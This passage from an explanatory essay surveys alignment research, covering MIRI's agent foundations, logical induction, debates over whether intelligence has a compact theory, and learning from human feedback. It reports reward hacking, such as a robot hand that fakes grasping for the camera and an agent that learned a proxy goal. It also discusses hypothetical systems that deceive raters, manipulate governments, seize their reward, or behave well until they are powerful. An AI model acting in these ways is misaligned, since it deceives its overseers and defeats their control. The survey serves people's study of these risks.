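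A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in *A* at 20 cents and ten in *B* at 30 cents, for $5. If the theorem-prover proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if it never proves either one individually. Such traders force the prices to reflect logical connections between statements.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave a procedure for setting prices that satisfy the criterion:

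1. List all the permitted traders in order, and on day *n* consider the first *n*.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any trade that could lose more than a copy's budget.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*). With these weights, the large trader can never lose more than $2 in total.
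4. Find prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true, and post them.

The large trader gains less than $1 in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), so it cannot exploit the market. If any single trader on the list could exploit the market, one of that trader's copies would make unlimited profits. The large trader would receive a fixed fraction of those profits and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own profits would also be unlimited. Its profits are limited, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

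Step 4 requires the traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, no price would be stable. But a trader that moves smoothly from buying at 49 cents to selling at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. This lets the reasoner have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without the usual paradoxes.

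The criterion implies many properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner. The prices converge over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent. It learns to assign high probabilities to a series of theorems if a fast program can list them, often long before they are proved. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is relevant to the problem of trusting a successor.

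The method is much less useful to an engineer. Garrabrant and colleagues state that it is not for practical use and describe its running time as "abysmal". The probability it gives each theorem approaches 1, but no program can calculate in general how long this takes, because such a program could be used to decide which statements have proofs, which is impossible. Nobody can direct the method to work on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also doesn't choose actions. The $5 and $10 problem requires sensible answers about what would follow from a false statement, and the method doesn't guarantee them.

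Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for an indirect benefit, expecting that scientists would find it easier to design reliable systems if they could relate those systems to an ideal method with known properties. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which AIXI is based, is also impossible to run, but its approach of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in practical statistics.

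Logical induction made a muddled subject much clearer, because one condition turned out to imply a dozen properties that researchers had pursued separately. But nobody has connected it to a trained network in a way that would explain, for example, why Claude 3.5 Haiku began to give instructions for a bomb. Outside reviewers disagreed about how valuable this kind of research was.

### Why MIRI worked on problems so far from real machines

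Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, defended its choice of problems in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He argued that creating a powerful AI without understanding why it works is dangerous, and that trial and error alone would not make a superintelligent system safe. He proposed finding gaps in understanding by asking what people still could not do if the task were much easier.

Soares gave the example of a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to factories and the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody would know how to program it. AIXI would not help, because it pursues a reward signal and might seize control of the signal. The programmer would have to define diamond in terms of the machine's model of the world, which might not contain anything recognisable as a carbon atom. Since unlimited computing power does not solve the problem, Soares concluded that people must be missing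 some ideas.

MIRI's researchers often cited chess as a precedent for finding the theory first. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. No computer could examine all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ lines, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 used an approximation of the same search. An ideal method can therefore help people design a working program even if no computer can run the method itself. It was much less certain that intelligence has an ideal method of this kind.

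Yudkowsky made the case as a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), set in a world that has aircraft but lacks Newton's physics. A member of the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Her visitor objects that nobody plans to travel to the Moon by cannonball and that real rockets have more pressing problems, such as exploding. She answers that people don't yet know which way to point a rocket to reach the Moon, and that aiming at where it appears in the sky won't work. She says the cannonball is the simplest case in which her colleagues can see their own confusion.

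With Newton's physics, the cannonball takes one line. If *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *R* the radius of the Earth, and there is no air, a ball fired horizontally near the ground needs a speed of

*v* = √(*gR*) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,400,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

MIRI uses the word "deconfusion" for research that makes a muddled concept clear enough to reason about. The dialogue is a good answer to people who thought MIRI expected to build an AGI directly out of its theorems. But it rests on the assumption that intelligence has compact laws, as motion does. Yudkowsky's parable of the adding machines rested on the same assumption.

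### MIRI's changes of course

Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Between about 2006 and 2012 it mainly tried to build a community of people who would think carefully about such risks. In 2013 it made agent foundations its focus.

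In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research that involved much more engineering. It kept most of this work private because it feared helping others build dangerous AI, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what it tried. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a small scale while it looked for a better plan.

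In a January 2024 update, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, made policy and communications the top priority. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the longer term and wanted more experimental work that could support safety standards.

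Some of MIRI's staff were also more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be, and now found it more plausible that people could build an AGI capable of destroying the world with few or no further advances in algorithms. By 2024 MIRI was worried that an approach nobody understood would work too soon, although Yudkowsky had written in 2007 that an idea for building AGI won't work until you know that it will.

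### The case for stopping

MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It starts by claiming that engineers grow modern AIs through training instead of crafting them, and so cannot choose what goals the AIs will have.

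In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people came to like sweet tastes and then invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AIs whose goals differ from what developers rewarded in similarly unpredictable ways. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to preserve humanity and would use the Earth's resources for its own ends. Developers could test weaker systems, but they would have only one chance with the first system able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should ban further AI progress by treaty and monitor large collections of computer chips, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

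MIRI had treated the lack of a theory as a reason to do mathematics, but came to treat it as a reason for everyone else to stop trying to build AGI. According to the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They would prefer to make people smarter first, for example by uploading human minds, and leave the problem to them rather than simply wait for mathematicians to solve it.

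Clara Collier replied in a review for *Asterisk* magazine that growing AIs may make them less alien, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. Evolution had no comparable source. She also objected that Yudkowsky's earlier case was about hand-built programs, yet he kept the same conclusion after the technology changed completely. In her view, the argument that people get only one chance depends on a sudden leap in AI ability, and the book does little to show that one will happen.

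On the point about human writing, MIRI replies that predicting people is different from being like them. An actor can learn to imitate a drunk without getting drunk. On the change of technology, a MIRI employee has argued that Yudkowsky always expected a powerful AI to be hard to align, however people built it, and that growing one makes this harder.

Few people dispute that AIs are grown, and Anthropic describes its own models in much the same way. But a system whose wants we can't predict won't necessarily want something fatal. The claim that it will depends on the comparison with evolution, and Collier has identified a real difference between the two cases. Her reply justifies less confidence in disaster than the book expresses, but it doesn't show that current methods are safe, because human writing also contains plenty of deceit and cruelty for a model to learn.

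### Who continues the work

The agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, and by early 2026 the institute's main recent work was the book and research on how to govern AI. Academics and small independent groups now carry on the mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy, for example, works on agents that must learn about a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. John Wentworth studies whether different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts, which bears on the problem of defining diamond for a machine.

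Hutter has gone back to AIXI with Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo. They think highly of a repair that MIRI's researchers published in 2015. The repair gives AIXI an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can also consult the device. When any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. An agent with such an oracle can reason about a world that contains agents as powerful as itself, which the original AIXI cannot do. The repaired agent still needs unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an AI that improves itself.

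Wyeth and Hutter also examined a simpler repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on an environment that repeats back whatever the agent has just done, and proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never learns this pattern reliably. They also proved that if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent can learn any environment that involves no chance. Both proofs allow an adversary to pick the actions, so it remains unknown how well the agent would learn if it picked its own.

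## The dispute over whether such a theory is possible or useful

AIXI can't run at all and logical induction is far too slow to use, so people who think this mathematics makes AI safer have to explain how. MIRI's supporters gave several explanations, often without distinguishing them. Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four of them in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*. Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations. Rice and Manheim found that researchers disagreed even about how this work was supposed to reduce risk.

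### Four arguments for agent foundations

The most modest argument, incidental utility, is that the research teaches people something relevant to safety, even if they ought to be doing something else. Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory for many years, argued that it helps people foresee failures caused by an AI's flawed decision procedures. He didn't compare its value with that of other safety research.

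The remaining arguments make a much stronger claim, that nobody will be able to align an AI smarter than people without this research.

According to the **deconfusion** argument, people can't align a mind while they are confused about what minds and goals are. The research doesn't have to end in an exact theory. Demski said in 2018 that he didn't think there was a true rationality, or even a true notion of intelligence, "out there in the world". But he was still confused about what those words describe, and safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while he remained confused.

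**Precise specification** is the attempt to develop a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its designers know how it reasons. In 2006 Yudkowsky described the mastery of rationality this would require as enough "to build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Demski expects people to achieve it some day.

**Prediction** is the aim of finding a theory that lets people work out roughly what any AI will do, including a trained network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended this aim, although some critics seemed to assume it was MIRI's. John Wentworth does defend it. He compares the theory he wants with statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure through the average behaviour of many particles. Physicists could in principle calculate the same things from quantum mechanics, but the calculations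 would be impractical.

### Understanding some AI or any AI

The difference between precise specification and prediction is easy to write in logic. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand the AI system *x* and predict its actions well enough to be satisfied. Precise specification requires

∃*x* *P*(*x*)

which means that there is at least one advanced AI people could understand in this way. Prediction requires

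∀*x* *P*(*x*)

which means that people could understand every advanced AI, however its developers made it. An engineer who can design one sound bridge has the first kind of knowledge, and an inspector who can judge any bridge has the second.

Rice and Manheim also distinguish precise theories from imprecise ones. By their definition, people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on a precise theory, but at most one on an imprecise theory. In their example, economists start with individual preferences, work up to trade and markets, and then to inflation and recessions. If each step supports the next, the theory of preferences is precise. An imprecise theory is closer to an analogy. It may give good predictions about the cases it was made for, but it can't support anything more elaborate.

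The four arguments therefore rest on different assumptions.

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some results bear on real failures, and the research doesn't do more harm by speeding up dangerous AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts help even without an exact theory, and this mathematics is a better way to get them than other research |
| Precise specification | An exact theory exists, people find it in time, and developers can and do build a system from it |
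| Prediction | An exact theory exists, and people can apply it to systems that were built without it |

Dai said he stopped working on decision theory partly because he worried that it could speed up dangerous AI. All the arguments except the one from incidental utility also assume that other kinds of safety research won't be enough. That assumption was central to the best-known outside assessment of MIRI's work.

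### Dewey's assessment for Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave MIRI money in 2016 but said it had strong reservations about the research. Daniel Dewey, who led its funding of technical AI safety, explained his own view the next year. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, wrote that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for the research. They fell back on a simple one:

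1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people won't be able to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So designers who lack such a description are likely to cause a catastrophe.

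Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of it that made them confident it was aligned. But he had three reasons for doubting that MIRI's mathematics would provide one.

He mainly doubted that the mathematics would fit the first advanced systems. He put the chance that it would at about 25 per cent, and much of that chance depended on advanced AI looking very different from the AI of 2017. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. He wrote that one might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of some ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how it could fail.

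Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers for their opinions on five of MIRI's papers, and they mostly saw little potential in the work for reducing risk. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put them off. He thought something similar had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a real advance. But the reviewers had generally understood the papers, and some called one of them novel and impressive.

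A commenter pointed out that all four technical advisers on the grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment, so they could have shared a blind spot. Another replied that one of the four, Christiano, had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside MIRI. Both points are fair, so the reviews are still evidence, but weaker evidence than Dewey thought.

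Because of these two doubts, he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. His last reason was that they would do other research. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, partly because such a system wouldn't need to understand human wishes perfectly. Even a rough understanding would rule out killing the user. He expected this other research to make the theory unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped significantly, so he lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent.

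Despite the 10 per cent figure, Dewey thought the research should continue at about its existing size, because few other people would fund it and MIRI's staff had recognised the risks of AI early.

### Soares's reply

Soares replied in the comments that Dewey's four steps were a decent summary, but he wanted to reword the third. He was worried about design choices that look small early on and later make a system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length. Programs that run past the end can read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, and attackers have exploited this for decades.

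He did not expect the code of an AGI to be bug-free or proven safe. A serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working, or make it so plainly misaligned that its developers could see they shouldn't use it. He thought a careful team would probably fail either by never managing to build AGI or by seeing that its system was misaligned and being unable to fix it in a reasonable time. Ways of directing a machine's thinking at the right problem would be especially hard to improvise late in the project.

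Soares also put less weight than Dewey on dangers that nobody had foreseen. MIRI had particular failures in mind, such as a system whose goal matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges from it as the system grows more capable. Soares expected a piece of mathematics to help with many such failures rather than fix just one. Understanding logical uncertainty, for instance, should help with many of them because any machine that reasons about the physical world has to cope with it.

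This makes MIRI's case more reasonable but also harder to check. If a result is supposed to help with everything in a general way, no particular failure can show that it didn't help. Dewey suggested applying the theory to existing systems. AlphaGo, for example, has to judge Go positions without finishing the calculation that would settle them. This is a kind of logical uncertainty, and perhaps the theory could explain how AlphaGo fails.

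Another commenter thought Dewey was wrong to expect a complete description of an AI. When several programs share the same data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for one another forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state what should happen, such as that a program that asks for a file will eventually get it, and then check the design against that statement. The logic deals with one class of errors, not with the program's speed or what appears on the screen. A theory of agents might be useful in the same limited way, though MIRI's results have not yet given engineers a tool like that.

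### Momentum or evolutionary fitness

In 2018 Ngo, then a sceptic about agent foundations, raised the more basic question of whether intelligence has a compact theory at all. He called the expectation that it does "realism about rationality".

Physicists define momentum as mass times velocity:

*p* = *mv*

This works for a planet or a tennis ball, and physicists can prove things with it. Evolutionary fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation for an animal's fitness. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic but would be a burden in a desert, so fitness depends on the whole animal and its environment. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because human thought and neural networks are both messy. He didn't think AIXI was a counterexample, because it relies on brute force, and calling it a simple theory of intelligence would be like calling physics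 a simple theory of biology.

Demski replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness, and that his reasons for doing the research didn't depend on the comparison. Biologists can't calculate an animal's fitness from its traits, but they still needed the theory of evolution. In his analogy, MIRI was telling biologists that they should want to discover evolution, and MIRI's critics were telling them they could do without it.

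Filan, who later interviewed Ngo about AGI safety, added that evolution does have exact equations. One is the Price equation. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit a trait unchanged, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of offspring, and Cov (the covariance) measures how far the two go together. Suppose half the beetles in a wood are green and have three offspring each, and the other half are brown and have one. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the green share rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent. The equation is exact, but someone has to count the offspring. A theory of intelligence might also consist of exact laws with messy inputs.

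Demski's answer is a good defence of deconfusion. It gives less support to precise specification, because nobody could build an animal from the theory of evolution.

By 2020, Ngo thought he had put the question badly, and that the real disagreement was about how much studying unlimited intelligence can teach us about actual AGIs. He argued that biologists, similarly, wouldn't learn much from imagining a perfectly fit animal that lived forever and had endless offspring. Demski replied that logical induction, although it takes a lot of computing power, was an attempt to move away from perfect reasoners, because it describes how a reasoner with limited time improves.

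### Kosoy's case for a formal theory

Vanessa Kosoy thought Ngo was wrong that intelligence is hard to formalize, and asked whether he had forgotten computational learning theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with proving how well a learner will do on cases it hasn't seen.

A textbook result shows the idea. A learner has a list of *N* possible rules and picks one that fits all of *m* randomly drawn examples. If a rule is wrong in more than a share ε of cases, the chance that it fits every example is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most *N* such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits is at most

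*N* × (1 − ε)ᵐ

With a million rules to choose from, 1,833 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that the chosen rule is right at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the rules are about.

This particular guarantee is nearly useless for neural networks. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, for which the formula requires about 1.1 billion examples. Networks of roughly that size learn to read handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy from 60,000. Learning theorists have sharper methods, but Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who took part in the discussion, knew of none that gave tight guarantees for the main successes of deep learning. Kosoy said this was because the field is young. The formula also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, while people worried about AGI often have in mind situations that never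 came up in training.

Another objection is that algorithms get more complicated as they get better. The school method for multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows, takes about *n*³ steps. Cleverer methods take about *n*^2.8 or *n*^2.4. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a billion steps and the cleverer ones take about 250 million or 16 million. But the faster methods are much harder to understand, and the best programs for thinking might likewise be hard to prove anything about.

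Kosoy replied that a theory could exist whether there is a best method simple enough for people to find or the methods get more complicated without end as they approach the limit. She thought mathematicians could hope to prove which is true. She expects a theory of intelligence to resemble computational complexity theory, which cryptographers depend on. Complexity theory shows which problems are hard and which guarantees are possible, though it doesn't supply the programs themselves. She also thinks safety needs a theory this general, because the danger comes from a general fact about optimisation: a system that optimises hard for an imperfect measure of what people want tends to score well on that measure while serving people badly.

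### Shah's argument about levels

Shah was willing to suppose that a rough theory of rationality exists. His objection was that engineers couldn't build enough on top of it.

People build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits that compute it. This works because the lower layers almost never fail. If each layer works 90 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, ten layers all work only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each works 99.99 per cent of the time, a hundred layers all work about 99 per cent of the time.

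An imprecise theory can therefore help with things one level above it. Doctors who know some evolutionary theory can see why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But nobody could explain a search engine in terms of logic gates, and engineers could build one only because logic gates are so dependable. Shah thought real AGI systems were at least two levels above MIRI's theories, since a theory of rationality would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AGI. He also thought those theories would always be too imprecise to help that many levels up, though he held both views with low confidence. Rice and Manheim note that Christiano seems to share the second view, because he expects the details of good reasoning to be messy.

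Filan wasn't convinced. He argued that a theory of agents might allow for errors in the level below, just as engineers design computers to keep working when some transistors fail. He also pointed out that people had built companies on rough theories of management, and the American government on a rough theory of liberty. Shah agreed that these were successes but thought each was only one level up from its theory.

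Demski argued that a safety case can be strong without an accurate model of everything if it depends on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that those assumptions would have to be about the system developers actually build. They agreed that their disagreement was over whether any theory of rationality is precise enough to support many levels of further work. Shah was more hopeful about safety research on machine learning itself, where even an imprecise idea applies directly to the system being built.

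### Which disagreements have been tested

Dewey's doubt about fit has held up well. The most capable systems of 2026 are language models, which came out of the kind of machine learning he had in mind, and their developers built them without MIRI's formalisms. But his 20 per cent estimate was for a mature theory, and agent foundations never became one, perhaps partly because of judgements like his. By Ngo's account, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and OpenAI $30 million, and nobody knows what a better-funded effort would have found.

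Soares's forecast has a mixed record. He expected that a careful team might well get stuck before it reached AGI, but developers have made much progress without getting stuck. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, writes that we are now much closer to AGI but have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. But developers can often see that their systems are misaligned and still struggle to fix them, as Soares predicted. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes.

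Dewey also expected some informative failures before any disastrous ones, and so far that has been the case. Investigators learned much from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* finds that fewer researchers now think alignment has to work the first time. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can improve step by step as models do, and the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". However, Dewey made an exception for systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to misbehave, and a record of small failures can't show whether such a system is coming.

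Whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like fitness is still an open question. Language models show that a messy system can be very capable, but this isn't evidence against a compact theory, just as early steam engines weren't evidence against thermodynamics. The lack of a precise theory after years of work is only slight evidence for Shah's view, because so few people have looked for one.

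The kind of theory that would be useful has changed, though. When AGI had no obvious design, it made sense to hope that people would understand one good design and build that. Companies now train networks that nobody designed in detail, so a theory that applied only to some other machine would probably come too late. A useful theory would have to cover these networks, which is a broader scope than precise specification offers but a narrower one than the "any AI" of the prediction argument.

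Ngo has come to support agent foundations for this reason. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both treated understanding intelligence as something people would need mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch, and overlooked the possibility that developers could build an AGI without understanding intelligence and then use such an understanding to align it. One early contributor to the field, whose work led to a MIRI paper on how programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, disagrees. He says agent foundations has little connection with aligning the AIs people are developing now, and that he does it because he loves the mathematics.

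## Training safe behaviour without a theory of intelligence

Dewey wanted to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano had argued in November 2016 that researchers should start working on aligning systems built with known methods, without waiting for anyone to understand intelligence. He put the chance of prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without new ideas about how intelligence works, at more than 10 per cent. One reason was the pattern that Sutton later called the bitter lesson.

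Christiano expected developers to train an AGI built without a theory of intelligence by reinforcement learning, with a reward that was easy to compute. He imagined one that ran a company and was rewarded for profit. It might make cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments or extort money from rivals. The shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware and its reward. Nobody yet had a method for training it to serve the shareholders' real interests, and he didn't think that building AGI would provide one. Developers could agree to restrict such systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

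He also thought researchers would lose little by starting before they knew what AGI would look like. Researchers who work on the most likely design have some probability *p* of being right, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most 1/*p* times as productive, or four times if *p* is a quarter.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that this is a very hard claim to support, because it has to rule out every method anyone could devise. If *W*(*m*) means that method *m* works, the claim is

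∀*m* ¬*W*(*m*)

and one working method would refute it. He added that strong evidence for the claim would be extremely valuable, because it would give developers a reason to coordinate on a different approach. His point about logic is a good reason not to be certain that alignment is infeasible. But MIRI's practical advice needs only the weaker claim that nobody will find a working method in time, and that claim doesn't have to cover every possible method.

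### Goertzel's plan to learn from early AGIs

Six years earlier, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel had defended building AGI before understanding it. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered people close to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. They held that anyone who built advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably wipe out humanity. Some of them had told him they hoped his own project would fail.

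Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Such a proof would have to rely on current physics, which scientists might revise, and on an exact definition of safety or friendliness, which nobody has. He also suspected that any intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building early AGIs such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their thinking and their ethics, and working out a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to go further or pause.

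Goertzel expected the experiments to produce a theory, whereas Christiano wanted methods that would work even if no theory was ever found. Developers have since carried out the first part of Goertzel's plan by building increasingly general systems and studying them. But they have gone on to build more capable systems without the theory or the collective decision he expected to follow from it.

### Learning from human feedback

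In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train a system by comparing examples of its behaviour, even if they could not write down what they wanted. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Developers later adapted the method to language models:

1. Start with a model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers.
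2. Have the model write two answers to the same request, and ask a person which is better. Repeat this many thousands of times.
3. Train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the scores of two answers, the usual rule is

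P(person prefers *A*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50 per cent. If *A* scores 2 points more, it gives 88 per cent. Only differences matter, so adding 10 points to every score would leave these percentages unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The score predicts what people will prefer, and truth affects it only as far as people notice and reward it.

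In the fourth step, training tries to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

Here *x* is the request and *y* the answer. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 1 to 50 per cent, a factor of 50. The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that answer is 0.39 points.

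The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the starting model wrote. Without it, training could find strange text that scores very highly and that no person would like. With it, the best possible model satisfies

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

If two answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores one 0.2 points higher, a β of 0.1 makes that answer about 7 (e²) times as likely as the other. A β of 0.01 makes it nearly 500 million times as likely. Developers who choose a small β are therefore relying on the reward model to be right about tiny differences.

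Reinforcement learning from human feedback is good at correcting faults that people can recognise but can't define, such as rudeness or ignoring half of a request. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI got this improvement without a theory of what makes an answer helpful.

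### What approval leaves open

People can reward only what they can see. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be grasping it. More careful raters or a second camera would have fixed this particular problem.

The problem is harder when the behaviour in training really is good. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Its training had rewarded getting the coin, but going right had earned the same reward.

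A language model could similarly learn to tell the truth or to say whatever the rater will believe. Wherever the rater can recognise the truth, both goals lead to the same answer. The training formula contains only answers and their scores, so it cannot distinguish between the two goals, and more examples of the same kind won't change this. The result then depends on which pattern the network's design and training make easiest to learn, as in the experiments on addition. Christiano accepted a version of this point in discussion, agreeing that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that tries to get reward, only one that gets a lot of it in situations like those in training.

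Developers can look for situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as a question to which they know the answer but the model has reason to think they don't. This narrows the possibilities, but only for goals that somebody has thought to test, and only if the model doesn't recognise the test.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's answers

Human approval also becomes less reliable when a system's work is too difficult for people to judge. Christiano proposed improving the overseers along with the system. Many copies of a modest AI, each working on a small part of a question, might together give better answers than one copy. Developers could train a new AI to give those better answers directly, make copies of it, and repeat the process. AlphaGo improved similarly. A search guided by the network plays better than the network alone, so training the network on the search's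 results improves both the network and the next search.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) contains Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's answers. Yudkowsky first argued that well-meaning parts don't always make a well-meaning whole. In his example, a huge number of workers, who each live for one day, know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by evening, must together invent a technique that requires calculus. Yudkowsky thought they could do it only by following rules they didn't understand, like clerks carrying out a computer program by hand. Their good intentions would then make no difference, because none of them could tell whether the result would be used for good or evil.

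Christiano agreed that aligned workers can carry out a misaligned process. But he thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation, and hoped to combine weak systems into more capable ones without introducing those kinds. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether difficult thinking can be broken into small enough pieces, and Christiano wanted to settle this by experiment.

Yudkowsky also described the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Developers can simply reward a program for solving the cube, but making sure it does only that is a new problem. Christiano's work excited Yudkowsky because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no properties that the person lacked, and so would avoid this problem. But he thought an AI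 would have to be smarter than the person to imitate them exactly, just as a person imitating a pocket calculator needs all of its abilities as well as their own. On his view, developers would therefore already need a safe superintelligence to start.

Christiano agreed that developers could not rely on exact imitation. He proposed that a more capable overseer examine the system's work with some insight into its internal reasoning, and that developers search for the situations in which the system was most likely to fail badly. He said that if either safeguard turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Prosaic alignment in his sense may therefore need some mechanistic understanding, even though it needs no theory of intelligence.

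Their deeper disagreement was about how training shapes a system. Yudkowsky expects trained networks to have odd flaws that ordinary inputs don't reveal, and a powerful system to run into them because it will keep producing unusual situations. Christiano replied that the system only has to avoid failures that nobody could recover from, rather than match people's wishes exactly. He said developers can leave a wide margin around those failures and keep training on the unusual situations as they arise.

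Yudkowsky usually argues from a comparison between training and evolution. A commenter points out that nothing in evolution worked to keep people's goals in line with what it selected for. Human developers can test an AI in situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour, and can use another AI that is nearly as capable to guide its training. The commenter compares the task to breeding an animal for docility, which is easier than breeding it to care about one precise and complicated thing.

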